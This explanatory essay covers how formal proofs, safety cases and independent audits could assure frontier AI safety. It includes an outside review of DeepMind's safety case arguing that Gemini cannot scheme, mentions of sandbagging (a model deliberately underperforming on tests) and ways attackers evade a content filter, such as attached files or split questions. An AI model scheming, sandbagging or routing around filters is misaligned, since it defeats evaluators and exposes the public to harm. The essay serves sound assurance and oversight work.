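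California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, while the EU's code of practice covers both fully. SB 53 also lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. If a framework promised a machine-checked proof that a filter runs on every request, officials would have a reason to ask for the certificate.

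As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Each body would need its own policy on when a proof counts toward certification.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. That wording doesn't specify whether an assessor should test the controls, read about them or demand a proof.

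### How aviation counts a proof

Aviation has had explicit rules for using proofs as evidence since 2011. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, lists objectives that a developer must meet, with the most objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A supplement, DO-333, explains when formal analysis may meet an objective in place of a test or a review. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must state and justify each assumption.

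When engineers test a program, they also measure which parts of it the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may be left over from an old version or do something nobody asked for. A proof doesn't provide this measurement, so DO-333 requires developers who replace tests with a proof to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and account for everything in the program. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are still necessary because the proof may assume something false about the machine. Airbus had replaced some tests of individual software components on the A380 with proofs even before DO-333.

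A similar rule for AI could let a developer prove that its filter sees every request, instead of testing this with millions of examples, if the developer also ran some tests on the live servers. The rule would not help decide what the filter should recognise, because DO-333 starts from written requirements and nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous request.

### Taking one claim apart

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power often ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its usual form. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence is a fact or document that people can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. They list formal methods as one type of evidence, alongside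 test results, expert judgment and records of real use. A safety case can therefore combine proofs with much weaker evidence, as long as it shows which part of the claim each piece of evidence supports.

A developer might claim that "this assistant will not give the public substantial help towards a biological weapon". To make the claim legible, the developer has to define "substantial". Help might count as substantial if it raises a beginner's chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks by more than ten percentage points, compared with using a search engine. The claim can then be split into parts that need different evidence.

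| Part of the claim | Best available evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The filter checks every request and reply | Proof about the serving code | Requests that reach the model by a route outside the proof |
| The filter recognises dangerous requests | Tests and attacks by experts | Wordings that nobody tried |
| The public gets the model that the auditor tested | Attestation | Weaknesses in the chip or its maker's keys |
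| Nobody can copy the weights and run them without the filter | Proofs about access and outgoing data, plus inspections | Dishonest staff, stolen disks, unverified hardware |
| The model gives little help even without the filter | Evaluations with the filter switched off | Abilities that the evaluators failed to draw out |

If the last part were certain, the filter would hardly matter, because the model couldn't help even without it. The developer would still have to show that the model the public uses is the one that was tested, and that a thief couldn't retrain a stolen copy until it became dangerous. The less certain the last part is, the more the case depends on the filter and the security of the weights.

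Evidence for the last part is expensive and often imprecise. Suppose 100 beginners try a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Fifty have only a search engine, and five of them succeed. The other 50 also have the assistant, and eight of them succeed. The assistant seems to raise the success rate by six percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19 points. The assistant could therefore provide no help, or it could raise the success rate by nearly twice the limit in the claim.

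The theorem about the filter's coverage needs careful wording. Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that examines only the finished text would act too late. The specification should require that no word reaches the user until the filter has approved the text up to that word. It should also cover attached files, stored answers and every product that uses the model. Even if the theorem is proved, someone could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces and ask each in a separate conversation, and the filter might check and approve every piece.

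An auditor who receives such a proof would have several jobs:

1. Read the theorem and its assumptions, and ask which products and routes they leave out.
2. Run current versions of at least two independent proof checkers on the certificate, on the auditor's own computer.
3. Compile the verified code and compare its hash with the one that the developer's servers attest to.
4. Send test requests through each product to look for routes that the theorem missed.
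5. State in the audit report which changes would end the conclusion's validity.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A proof suits this well because a program can mark the conclusion as out of date within seconds if the attested hash changes, and the developer can restore it by supplying a certificate for the new code. Test results on what the filter recognises are harder to expire automatically, since attackers may find a new trick while the code stays the same.

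Some invented numbers show how much the proof might add. Suppose that 0.5% of dangerous requests skip the filter because of a programming error, that the filter misses 2% of those it checks, and that the model gives substantial help with 30% of the requests that get through. The chance that a dangerous request succeeds is then about 0.75%. To prove that no request skips the filter, the developer would have to find and fix the error, which would reduce the chance to 0.6%.

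The gain is much larger if an attacker knows about the error. An attacker who has noticed, for example, that attached files skip the filter can use them every time, which raises the chance of success to 30%. A proof removes that route. However, no proof rules out a wording that the filter misses, and an attacker who looked for one and found it would succeed just as often.

### A safety case under review

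In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the safety case as outsiders and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

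DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these capabilities. If both premises are true, Gemini can't cause severe harm by scheming. A proof checker would immediately accept that inference, but it wouldn't check whether the premises are true.

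The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, checked each step of the argument for reasons to doubt it, and built three arguments that the system was unsafe to deploy. They took this adversarial approach because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe.

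Many of the reviewers' objections concerned missing definitions. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. It also didn't specify whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have in use. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. A formal proof would be impossible without these definitions too.

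The reviewers also questioned whether harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, but the losses from the CrowdStrike update were well above it. These accidents show that access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls can be enough for severe harm, though they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

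The reviewers rated DeepMind's tests as moderate evidence that the model did badly at the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The reviewers also argued that product tests are not enough for such a serious decision, and that the developer should provide evidence about how it builds and supervises the system, as aircraft and medical-device makers do.

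Some of this criticism may be harsher than DeepMind's paper deserves. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard. They had little contact with DeepMind and saw no confidential evidence. Bloomfield co-developed their method, Assurance 2.0, so their review isn't an independent test of it. They also praised DeepMind for stating its argument openly enough for others to attack.

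They mostly advise future reviewers on what to request: the decision that the safety case supports, a description of the system and its surroundings, the developer's hazard analysis, and how long the conclusion should remain valid. They say that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back for its missing parts before spending more time on it. Grading each piece of evidence by how strongly it supports the claim made them think more carefully, but the results were not directly useful.

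A related problem is that the person who approves a system may not understand the case for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to show that whoever wrote it understood the risks, but an AI system can now produce a coherent document that nobody understands. They suggest checking whether decision-makers can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such checks but not yet tried them on real decision-makers. A long machine-written proof makes the problem worse, since an official may know that a checker accepted it and still be unable to say what would happen if an assumption failed.

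### False comfort and the auditor's fee

Audits and proofs of minor properties can make people feel safer than they are. A developer that had proved only that its filter runs on every request could advertise the whole assistant as "formally verified". Financial auditors face a similar misunderstanding, which they call the expectations gap. The public often believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

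Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily drift towards what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. Proofs could strengthen this tendency, because the properties people can prove are usually the ones they can state most clearly. In the example with invented numbers, a perfect proof about the filter's coverage removed only a fifth of the risk from ordinary requests. A team that spent most of its budget on that proof would have little left to address the filter's mistakes, which caused most of the risk.

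One proposal is for audit reports to state their scope, assurance level and assumptions in a standard form. This helps careful readers, but a company can still quote the favourable sentence and leave out the rest. The auditor therefore needs to be free to correct the company in public, and may hesitate to do so if it depends on that company for income.

Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of how serious the consequences can be when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so an auditor would have trouble spreading its income among many clients. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. At lower levels, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and staff to wait for a period before moving between an auditor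 and a developer.

Anthropic addresses part of this problem by barring its most trusted evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially, according to Clubic. METR also doesn't share its embedded team's work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But even without paying evaluators, a developer can influence them by choosing which ones to admit and how much to show them. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

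Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. It would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports, so that someone besides the auditor and the company could judge whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct.

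Anyone can recheck a proof if its certificate is public, so checking proofs depends less on the auditor's independence than the rest of an audit does. Independence matters more when the auditor decides which claims to examine and how to describe what nobody has proved. For the claim about biological weapons, an honest report could say that the auditor rechecked the proof that the filter sees every request. It would have to say just as prominently that experts have tested what the filter recognises but nobody has proved it.
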